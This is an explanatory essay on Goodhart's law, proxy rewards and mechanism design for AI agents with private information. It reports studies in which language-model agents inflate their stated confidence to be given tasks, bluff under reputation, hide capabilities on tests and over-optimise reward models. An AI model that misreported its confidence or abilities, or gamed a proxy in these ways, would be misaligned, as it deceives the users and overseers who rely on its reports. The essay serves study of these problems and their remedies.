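# Goodhart's Law and Strategic Misreporting: Proxy Rewards for AI Agents with Private Information

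## Proxies, private information and reports

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to steer behaviour. For example, a government that wants good schools cannot measure their quality directly, so it rewards test scores. Similarly, a company that wants a helpful AI system trains it on user ratings. In both cases the reward changes behaviour, which changes what the measurement means.

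Strategic misreporting is one way this can happen. Many measures depend on what the rewarded party says or shows about itself, and that party knows things that the person setting the reward does not. An AI agent asked "how likely are you to finish this task?" draws on an estimate that nobody else can see. If shading that estimate earns more reward than reporting it truthfully, the person setting the reward will get shaded estimates. Economists have long studied such situations in mechanism design, the design of rules for people with private information, and during 2026 several research groups applied the same tools to AI agents.

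### Where the laws come from

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and set targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards that goal. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in an economy) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property bust explained some of this, but Goodhart (2018), in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, recalled that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had targeted.

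The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper on British monetary management. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had only limited observation to support it. The theory came from the Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas. It holds that a new rule changes people's incentives, so a relationship observed under the old rule is a poor guide to behaviour under the new one. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that critique and also covers the incentives of authorities, who want to look successful once they have set a target and may tolerate manipulation.

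The best-known version of Goodhart's Law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities, whereas Goodhart was writing about the money supply. Strathern's wording is also stronger than Goodhart's because it omits his qualifier "tend to".

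Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, formulated a similar law at about the same time as Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably came first. Campbell's law is that the more a quantitative indicator matters for social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid to teach children who had fallen behind, and the amount depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test.

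Campbell's law centres on people with motives, whom Goodhart's sentence does not mention. A regularity can collapse without anyone cheating, so Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into variants.

### A running example

Suppose a coordinator, which may be a person or a program, has tasks to assign to a pool of AI agents. It asks each agent for its chance of success and gives a task to any agent that states at least 0.8. One agent privately believes that its chance is 0.7. It gains 0.05 from getting the task, whether or not it succeeds, so it does better by stating 0.8 than by truthfully stating 0.7, which would gain it nothing.

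The model in *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) provides a rationale for this kind of cutoff. A user can do a task herself at a cost *e*, with certain success, or delegate it to an AI agent for a smaller fee *c*. Success is worth *r*, and the agent succeeds with probability *ρ*. Delegating brings her *rρ* − *c* on average and doing the work herself brings *r* − *e*, so she should delegate when *ρ* is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*. If success is worth 1 and delegating saves her 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8. Delegating to an agent with a 0.7 chance of success then leaves her 0.1 worse off, on average, than doing the work herself.

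The coordinator is the *designer*, who sets the reward and wants the goal achieved. Economists usually call the designer the "principal". The *agent* is the person or AI system that acts or reports and collects the reward. The *goal* is what the designer wants but cannot measure directly, in this case that tasks go to agents likely to complete them. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the designer rewards instead, here the stated probability. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising the proxy weakens or destroys its relation to the goal.

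*Private information* is what the agent knows and the designer does not, such as its beliefs, abilities, costs or preferences. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives several reasons why an AI agent has plenty of it, even though someone owns the computer it runs on. The agent works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, which its supervisor may never have seen. Its behaviour depends on parameters that people can inspect but mostly cannot interpret. It may also show its reasoning selectively or hide it. The agent "knows" this information at least in the sense that it affects what the agent does, and the designer cannot access it.

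A *type* is a full description of an agent's private information when it enters the interaction. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) write it as *t* = (*A*, *u*, *h*, *π*), where *A* is the set of actions the agent can carry out, *u* is its payoff from each action in each state of the world, *h* is its belief about which state holds, and *π* describes the further signals it will receive before it acts. A type covers motive as well as skill, so two agents with the same belief, 0.7, are of different types if one gains 0.05 from the task and the other gains nothing. Bergemann and colleagues allow *u* to be either a literal reward or shorthand for choices coherent enough to look like the pursuit of one, so the formalism applies whether or not AI systems have objectives in any richer sense.

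### What can count as a report

A *report* is any statement or behaviour from which the designer infers the agent's private information. The simplest kind is the stated probability in the running example, which the agent can raise or lower without effort. Much the same is true of self-descriptions, such as a model's answer when asked what it prefers or whether it followed an instruction.

Even when the designer runs a test, an able agent can lower its score by choosing wrong answers. The theory of Bergemann and colleagues assumes that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one, so it can pass for a less capable type but never for a more capable one. Under that assumption, a high score is hard evidence of capability, while a low score is only the agent's claim to lack it. The assumption holds only if the test cannot be passed without the ability, and the pupils in Texarkana showed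 that some tests can be.

Proposed actions also convey information. When a coding agent proposes to rewrite a whole module, it implies that a one-line repair would not be enough, and its supervisor may have no independent way to check.

The user can also look at the agent's track record of successes and failures on earlier tasks. This record is harder to fake than a self-reported number, but the agent still has some influence over it. In the model by Arghal and colleagues, the user learns whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that she doesn't delegate the task and no failure goes on its record.

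### Misreports, errors, hidden actions and bad proxies

A *misreport* is a report that differs from the agent's private information because the difference raises its payoff. For example, an agent misreports if it believes it has a 70% chance of success but states 80% to raise its payoff. An agent that believes and states 80% but succeeds 70% of the time has made an honest error. The coordinator sees the same number and suffers the same loss in both cases, but the two problems need very different fixes. For this reason, *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the agent's belief *q* from its report *r*. Calibration, the matching of probabilities to observed frequencies, can bring *q* closer to the truth, but it gives the agent no reason to make *r* equal to *q*.

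Honest error is common among large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most current AI agents. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chance of success on tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates, as one would expect if they believed those estimates.

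Experiments can separate error from strategic misreporting. Arghal and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked for its confidence outside any game. Its confidence averaged 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a gap of 0.096. When they asked within a game that rewarded the model whenever a user delegated to it, the gap doubled to 0.192. The original gap appears to be error, and the incentive caused the increase. In a simpler version of the game, they told the model its true chance of success, so it could not be mistaken about its own ability. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

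Misreporting also differs from *hidden action*, where the agent does something that the designer cannot see. Economists call the problem of hidden action moral hazard and that of hidden information adverse selection. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine whose owner cannot observe how hard an employee works. The employee finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the employee shirks. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the employee and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433, without the owner needing any report from the employee. In the running example, hidden action would begin after the coordinator has assigned the task, if the agent then put too little effort into it. An agent can also do both, overstating its chance of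 success to win the task and then neglecting it.

Finally, a badly chosen proxy can cause problems even when no one misreports. When Soviet planners rewarded nail factories by the weight of their output, the factories made only their largest nails, though the reported weights could all have been accurate. Likewise, a coordinator might define success as passing automatic tests that don't check for what its customers need. Even if an agent honestly reported its chance of passing, the customers would still get the wrong software.

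### Two routes to a misreport

An agent may misreport because it foresees how the designer will use the report. For example, an agent told that the cutoff is 0.8 may work out that a report of 0.7 wins nothing, and report a higher number instead. Experiments test for this by stating the payoffs in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues fixed each agent's proposed answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report again under various payoff rules, in a setting where the two highest of six agents were selected. When the payoff depended only on selection, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral repeat of the question, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Arghal and colleagues also asked their model what payoff it expected from each possible report. When the expected payoffs differed, the model chose the report with the higher one about 95% of the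 time.

Training can also produce this behaviour without foresight. A developer might retrain the coordinator's agents on their own logs and reinforce whatever came before a completed job. In those logs, agents that stated 0.8 got jobs and completed some of them, while those that stated 0.7 got none and so left nothing to reinforce. After enough rounds, the agents would state 0.8 for tasks of this kind, even if nothing inside them represents a cutoff or a coordinator. Arghal and colleagues make the related point that a drive to maximise engagement or revenue need not be malicious, and that nobody has to design it in, because tuning models on human feedback has already produced manipulative and sycophantic behaviour.

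An agent that misreports through foresight responds to the current rule, so a new rule can change its reports at once. A trained habit reflects the rule used in training and may persist long after that rule is gone. Training can also raise the agent's internal estimate along with its stated one. The two then match, so the result counts as honest error even though an incentive caused it. Part of the 0.096 that Arghal and colleagues measured outside their game could have arisen this way, but their experiment cannot show whether it did.

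### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting misreports, from people or from AI systems, comes down to a short argument:

1. The agent's reward depends on its report.
2. The agent knows something relevant to the goal that the designer does not.
3. The agent's objective differs from the goal.
4. A false report is feasible, and nothing reliably punishes it.

Therefore the agent will misreport the proxy. Each premise can be attacked.

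The running example satisfies all four. The coordinator assigns the task based on the stated number, and only the agent knows that its actual estimate is 0.7. The coordinator benefits only if the task succeeds, while the agent receives 0.05 either way. The agent can also state 0.8 as easily as 0.7. An agent that believed 0.3 would have the same reason to state 0.8, so if every agent gains from selection, every agent meets the threshold and the coordinator learns nothing from the answers. The rule is therefore not *incentive compatible*, a term for rules under which no agent gains by misreporting.

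Total collapse is the extreme case. Arghal and colleagues cite Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of costless messages, in which the sender's messages carry less information as the two parties' objectives move apart, until they carry none. The extent to which the third premise holds affects how informative the proxy remains.

The fourth premise needs the word "reliably" because failures, reputation and fines do not always expose or deter misreporting. An agent with a true 0.8 chance of success fails one task in five and an agent with a 0.7 chance fails three in ten, so by ordinary statistical standards it takes roughly a hundred tasks to tell them apart. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-round game with reputation. If the user takes the agent to be honest, she reads a failure after a confident report as bad luck. A bluff then does no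 harm to the agent's reputation, and an agent that profits from delegation will bluff. Fines can also be too small or too rare to deter misreporting. If an agent gains 0.05 by misreporting, a fine of 0.2 imposed one time in ten takes away only 0.02 on average and leaves it 0.03 ahead.

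## The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by cause, building on a list Garrabrant published in 2017. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for measurement noise. In the *extremal* variant, strong selection reaches a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In the *causal* variant, the designer's action breaks that relationship, and in the *adversarial* variant, an agent with different objectives breaks it. The variants often occur together, and an agent with its own objectives can cause any of the other three.

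The regressional and extremal variants need only a designer who chooses among options. The designer can see each option's proxy value *M* but not its goal value *G*. The designer sets a threshold and keeps every option whose proxy value reaches it. In the running example, the coordinator keeps every AI agent that states at least 0.8.

### Regressional Goodhart

The simplest model is *M* = *G* + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. An option with a very high proxy value probably has a high goal value and also a lucky draw of noise, so its goal value tends to be lower than its proxy value suggests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much lower. If *G* and the noise are normal, independent and average zero, the expected goal value of an option with proxy value *m* is

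*m* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(noise)).

When both have variance 1, the fraction is one half. A proxy value of 4 then implies an expected goal value of 2 and expected noise of 2.

For example, a developer might score a hundred draft answers with a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, and publish the top one. Part of that draft's score will come from the reward model's errors. The coordinator has the same problem even if every agent is honest, because agents that overestimate themselves will be overrepresented among those that state at least 0.8.

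Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild. In the example with equal variances, an option with a proxy value of 4 is worth 2 on average and an option with a proxy value of 3 is worth 1.5, so the designer should still pick the one with the higher proxy value. To estimate how good that option is, the designer can shrink its score by the right fraction or measure it again with an instrument whose errors are independent of the first instrument's.

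### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy takes values so unusual that its past relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

In the first, *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that works well enough over the range the designer has seen. Suppose the true quality of an answer is *L* − 0.05*L*², where *L* is its length in hundreds of words. If the designer has seen only answers of up to 200 words, the squared term has never exceeded 0.2, and *L* alone looks like a good proxy. Quality peaks at 1,000 words, where it is 5 and the proxy is 10. At 2,000 words, quality is back to zero and the proxy has risen to 20. Gao and colleagues describe how a reward model could make this mistake about length, and they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

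The other way is a *change of regime*, where the designer has the right relationship for the observed region but a different one holds beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the highest readings go with more damage than the designer expects. Or suppose a coding agent earns reward for the speed of its programs. At first it gains speed by finding better algorithms, but once it has found the fastest correct program, it can gain more speed only by skipping some of the work.

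Limits on which options exist can also produce an extremal effect. Suppose the goal *G* and the proxy *M* are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, but no option has *M*² + *G*² above 25. Options with a proxy value of 3 have an average goal value of about 2.4. At a proxy value of 4.9, the goal value cannot exceed 1, because 4.9² is about 24. A designer who draws more and more options and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will do better at first, but will end up near *M* = 5 and *G* = 0, which is no better than picking at random. Without the limit, the expected goal value would keep rising by 0.8 for every unit of the proxy.

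The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the training of current language models in similar terms. Early in training, a high proxy reward correlates with genuine quality. With further optimisation, the model produces outputs increasingly unlike those used to build the proxy, and their score depends mostly on superficial features.

### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart arises when the designer intervenes on the proxy instead of selecting from existing cases. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. Picking the longest answers from an existing pile will tend to yield informative ones, but ordering the writer to produce longer answers will mostly make them longer without making them more informative. The problem is causal if it goes away when the designer only selects cases where the proxy is already high.

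Manheim and Garrabrant describe three such interventions. In a *shared cause* intervention, the designer acts on a cause of both the goal and the proxy. For example, access to more source documents might make an assistant's answers both more accurate and better rated, so the designer provides the maximum number of documents for every answer. Accuracy may well improve, but the remaining differences in ratings come from other factors and predict accuracy less well.

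In an *intermediary* intervention, the designer changes a variable on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. If accuracy increases users' trust and trust increases their ratings, then making the assistant sound more trustworthy raises its ratings without changing its accuracy. In *metric manipulation*, the designer sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes students' grades.

All of this can happen even when the designer is right about how the world works. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner uses an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Ignorance can make things worse. In *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi found that a system that learns from data without accounting for their causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal.

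### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own objectives responds to the designer's proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the cases by whether the designer has offered the agent an incentive. In *adversarial misalignment*, the designer has offered none, but the agent knows that the designer will select on the proxy and arranges the options beforehand. In a *cobra effect*, the designer's reward gives the agent a reason to raise the proxy.

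They name their main model of adversarial misalignment after Campbell's law:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

Here R is the regulator, their term for the designer, and A is the agent. Each has a goal *G* and selects on a metric *M*, and the agent chooses its metric after seeing the designer's. *X* is the part of the designer's proxy that is unrelated to the designer's goal.

For example, suppose a website shows its users whichever draft answers get good ratings. G_R is how useful a draft is, and X is how confident it sounds, which raises the rating without making the draft more useful. The agent that writes the drafts wants to promote a sponsor's product, and G_A is how much a draft promotes it. Each variable is independently −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives 27 kinds of draft.

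The agent submits only drafts for which M_A is 1. These are the confident drafts that favour the sponsor and the hesitant drafts that count against it. The two kinds are equally common, so the average slant of the submitted drafts is zero, and an audit of that average would find nothing wrong.

The website then shows only drafts with a rating, M_R, of at least 1. A hesitant draft cannot reach this, because its usefulness is at most 1 and its tone subtracts 1. The website's selection therefore removes every hesitant draft. Every confident draft that the agent submitted favours the sponsor, so users see only drafts that favour the sponsor.

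If the agent had submitted everything, the displayed drafts would have had an average slant of 0 and an average usefulness of 2/3. With the agent's selection, the average slant is 1 and the average usefulness is 1/2. Usefulness falls because the agent held back the drafts with a neutral tone, so tone now determines more of the rating.

The agent's goal and metric start out uncorrelated here because X has mean zero. If X is independent of G_A, the covariance of G_A and M_A is the mean of X times the variance of G_A, so it is zero only when the mean of X is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant state the result for a normal X with any mean, which is slightly too general. With a positive mean, the agent's selection would be somewhat biased toward its goal from the start, and an audit could detect the bias.

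The scheme relies on private information. The website could reject slanted drafts if it could measure each draft's slant, or subtract the effect of tone from the rating if it could measure tone separately.

Cobra effects get their name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, which left more cobras than before. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the reward changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent then raises the proxy through a cause, such as breeding, that the designer had overlooked or assumed to be constant. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent only selects among what already exists, for example by running a task twenty times and submitting the run with the best score. This selection worsens the regressional or extremal effect.

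The misreport in the running example is a normal cobra effect. The coordinator made selection worth 0.05 to the agent and assumed that stated probabilities would keep matching beliefs. The agent then changed its stated probability directly.

### When optimisation does harm

Optimising a proxy is wasteful if further effort raises the proxy without changing the goal, and harmful if it makes the goal worse. *Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, points out that harm is surprisingly hard to produce in a simple model. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise, more optimisation still improves the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions.

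El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens as a designer keeps an ever smaller fraction of options with the highest proxy values. They assumed that the error, *M* − *G*, is independent of the goal, and showed that the result depends on how often very large errors occur.

With normally distributed goals and errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors are a tenth as spread out as the goal, the designer can safely select down to roughly one option in 5 × 10²¹. The expected goal value keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal between 0 and 1, the expected goal value rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call such a result *weak* Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless but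 does no damage.

The damage comes from power-law errors, where huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The average of the errors above a given size is a fixed multiple of that size. If the multiple is 5/3 and the threshold is 3, a worthless option (goal value 0) needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and the average error among those that pass is 5. An ideal option (goal value 1) needs an error of at least 2, and the average is about 3.33. The average proxy value is therefore 5 for the worthless options that pass and about 4.33 for the ideal ones, so among the options that pass, a higher proxy value is a sign of a worse option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *strong* Goodhart. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value first improves and then falls back to its value with no selection.

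The correlation between proxy and goal among the top options depends on how the errors compare with the goal. It tends to 1 if very high goal values are more common than very large errors. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb that a designer whose proxy has an overall correlation of 0.9 with the goal should not be more selective than taking the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and taking the top 1% safely requires 0.99995.

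They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designer underestimates how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The candidate that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available score was 56,539.

Errors can also depend on the goal, and the result can then be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every goal value, but extreme errors are more common for worse options. Optimising the proxy then makes the expected goal value fall without limit.

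*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines the outcomes more carefully. Goodhart's law is *benign* if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, *weak* if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law example above is only weak, because the goal returns to its average.

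Majka and El-Mhamdi found that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, dependence between them changes the size of the effect but not its type. Suppose the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5. If the two are independent, the expected goal is about 0.67 times a very high proxy value. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.62, and a covariance of −0.3 raises it to 0.78. Goodhart's law remains benign as long as the goal varies more than the error, as it does in all three cases.

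In their second case, the goal is never negative, and a large error is likely only when the goal is close to zero. As the designer demands a higher proxy value, the expected goal falls to zero, which is strong Goodhart. It falls faster, rather than slower, when large errors are rarer, because with thinner tails an error of a given size requires an even smaller goal value. A designer who checks only how often large errors occur could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

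Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they did not consider an adversary. A strategic agent would create this kind of dependence. In the running example, any agent that believes its chance is below 0.8 adds just enough to reach the cutoff, so its error is 0.8 minus its belief, and the least able agents have the largest errors.

Optimising a proxy can also do harm when there is no noise. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several valuable features compete for the same resources and the proxy covers only some of them. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. Suppose value is the sum of happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither can be negative, and resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20. A designer who maximises happiness alone ends up with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0, for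 a total of 4.25. That is a loss for a designer who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, and a small gain for one who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4. Neth's condition for harm is that the starting point contains so much of some omitted feature that no gain on the proxy could make up for losing it.

### Over-optimisation in trained systems

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from Gao and colleagues. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against these imitations. They did this with best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher scores.

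The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each method:

Best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original model. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly that gain erodes. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed it on values up to 60,000.

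They used Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy to interpret the curves. Under their assumptions, regressional Goodhart alone can slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller β, meaning that optimising against them degraded the gold score less. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a later proof that such a penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, because some model always earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a small penalty while doing badly on the goal.

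Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial Goodhart. They thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. The curves are therefore limited evidence about current agents. The models in the 2026 delegation experiments described earlier raised their stated confidence when the payoff rule rewarded it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how often optimising a proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall outside language tasks. They generated small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent must cross, paired each true reward with a series of proxies that differed from it more and more, and optimised the proxies to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

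Their explanation is geometric. Every way of behaving corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, and every reward function is a direction in that space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, moving along it improves both at first. When the agent reaches a wall, it slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may point away from the goal. Further optimisation brings the agent to more walls, and it may turn away from the goal at any of them.

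If the designer can put an upper bound on the angle between proxy and goal, Karwowski and colleagues can calculate when to stop optimising so that no goal within that angle gets worse. Stopping there prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. A bound that is too small removes the guarantee. Choosing a better proxy cannot guarantee safety on its own either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that there are essentially no pairs of different reward functions for which optimising one can never harm the other.

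### Disputes over the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of Garrabrant's original list, argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. Suppose average basketball ability rises with height across the whole range. Someone who picks players by height will not get the best player, but height was already an imperfect measure, and selecting by it has not made it a worse one. The critique suggests reserving the name for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

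The critique is largely right about the consequences, but whether the relationship between goal and proxy collapses depends on how one measures it. In the normal model, each extra unit of proxy brings the same expected gain in the goal, however high the proxy goes. But the correlation among the selected options shrinks towards zero, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved, and Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. According to the critique, this shrinkage is probably not what the taxonomy was meant to capture. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect "benign", which keeps it in the taxonomy without suggesting that it is dangerous.

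The critic also considers "adversarial" too broad. The other variants have statistical or causal definitions, while this one refers to agents, so it is hard to show that the four categories are separate or that they cover everything. The critic came to accept the mixed definitions as probably the best available, but still wanted finer divisions. One of these is a reward with the right optimum but bad incentives along the way. For example, if a tax takes 10% of incomes up to $100,000 and 15% of the whole income above that, a person earning $100,000 loses money by accepting a small raise. Another division, which includes strategic misreporting, is corrupted information, where the agent has so much influence over reporting that deceiving the designer is easier than achieving the goal.

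Manheim replied in the comments that the joint paper had already acknowledged that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others and needed more work. He added that, according to his later research, every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He thought many of these cases involve a designer and an agent, but some are instead tragedies of the commons, where everyone overuses a shared resource.

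Manheim's reply suggests that the taxonomy combines two kinds of label. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the relationship between proxy and goal fails, while "adversarial" describes who made it fail. A single case can therefore have one label of each kind. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), for instance, derives a formula for how an agent shifts its report in response to a scoring rule, and calls this a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart. It is also adversarial, because the agent shifts its report for its own benefit.

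A more basic objection is that the proxy may not be the problem. Neth observes that proxies have advantages when the goal is too complicated to measure, so their omissions do not show that using them is a mistake. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz goes further and traces every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of how the designer's action, the goal and the measurement affect one another. The designer may be wrong about which things cause which (structure), about the size or shape of an effect (function), or about how chance enters (randomness). On this view, a designer who knew all the relevant facts could work out the best action, and the imperfect proxy would do no harm.

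That account fits many of the examples above, including the recommendation algorithm and the overlong answers, but it fits private information less well. Suppose the coordinator understands perfectly that every agent will state at least 0.8. It still cannot tell an agent with a 0.7 chance from one with a 0.9 chance, because only the agent has that information. A better theory of the agent's behaviour will not supply it. The coordinator needs a rule that gives each agent a reason to reveal it.

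The usual remedies have the same problem, because most assume that a proxy's errors won't change when the designer corrects for them. If a designer discounts every stated probability by a tenth, agents will soon state higher ones. To avoid extreme values, a designer can stop optimising early or *quantilise*, which means choosing at random from, say, the top tenth of options rather than taking the best. Both methods limit how far the proxy is optimised, but a false report of 0.8 is not an extreme value. Neth discusses stopping or changing the proxy once it starts to harm the goal, but the designer will find it hard to notice the harm when the goal is difficult to measure.

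| Variant | Needs an agent with private information? | Usual remedy | Does the remedy survive a strategic agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | No | Discount high scores, or check the winner with a second, independent measure | Discounting does not, because the agent inflates its report to compensate. A second measure does if the agent cannot influence it. |
| Extremal | No | Stop early, penalise unusual behaviour, or quantilise | Partly. These limit extreme outcomes but miss false reports within the normal range. |
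| Causal | No | Check that the proxy is raised by way of the goal, or select without intervening | Usually not. The agent can intervene on the proxy itself, even if the designer only selects. |
| Adversarial | Usually, because the designer could otherwise see and correct the distortion | Keep the proxy secret or randomise it, or choose a rule under which honesty pays | Secrecy lasts only until the agent works out the proxy. A rule that makes honesty pay survives if it has the agent's objectives right. |

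## Measures that agents can distort

The agent in the running example can overstate a probability without any effort, but most measures are harder to distort. A student who wants a higher test score has to drill for the test or get hold of the questions, and a website owner who wants a higher search ranking has to rewrite the site's pages. Because distortion takes effort, the designer can still learn something about the goal from the measure. How much the designer can learn depends on the size of the reward, since a larger reward makes more distortion worth the effort.

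### Effort that the measure misses

An agent can distort a measure without falsifying anything if it works on what the designer measures and neglects the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard model of this and discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

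Suppose a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into tested skills and *t*₂ into untested ones, at a private cost *C*. The designer observes only *t*₁ and pays α for each unit of it. If the test is accurate, the best rate is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

*B*₁ is the value to the designer of one more unit of tested effort, and *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of untested effort. The fraction *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, built from the second derivatives of the cost, is the amount of untested effort that one more unit of tested effort displaces. The designer should therefore pay the value of the tested effort minus the value of the untested effort it displaces. If the teacher dislikes risk and the test is noisy, the best rate is even lower.

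For example, let both kinds of effort be worth 1 per unit and let the teacher's cost be (*t*₁² + *t*₂² + *t*₁*t*₂)/2 − *t*₁ − *t*₂, where the last two terms reflect that the teacher enjoys some teaching. Each unit of tested effort displaces half a unit of untested effort, so the best rate is 0.5. With no bonus, the teacher puts 0.67 into each, and the total surplus (the value to the designer less the teacher's cost) is 2. A rate of 1, which pays the full value of tested effort, does no better than no bonus: the teacher puts 2 into tested skills and nothing into the others, and the surplus is again 2. At the best rate, the surplus is 2.17.

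Sometimes the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without these. They prove that the owner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They assume that the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed would then lead the contractor to put all of that work into speed.

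The designer can also divide the tasks between workers. In the same model, the best division gives the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A company could likewise reward one AI agent for writing code that passes tests and have a second agent, with no numerical target, review the code for readability.

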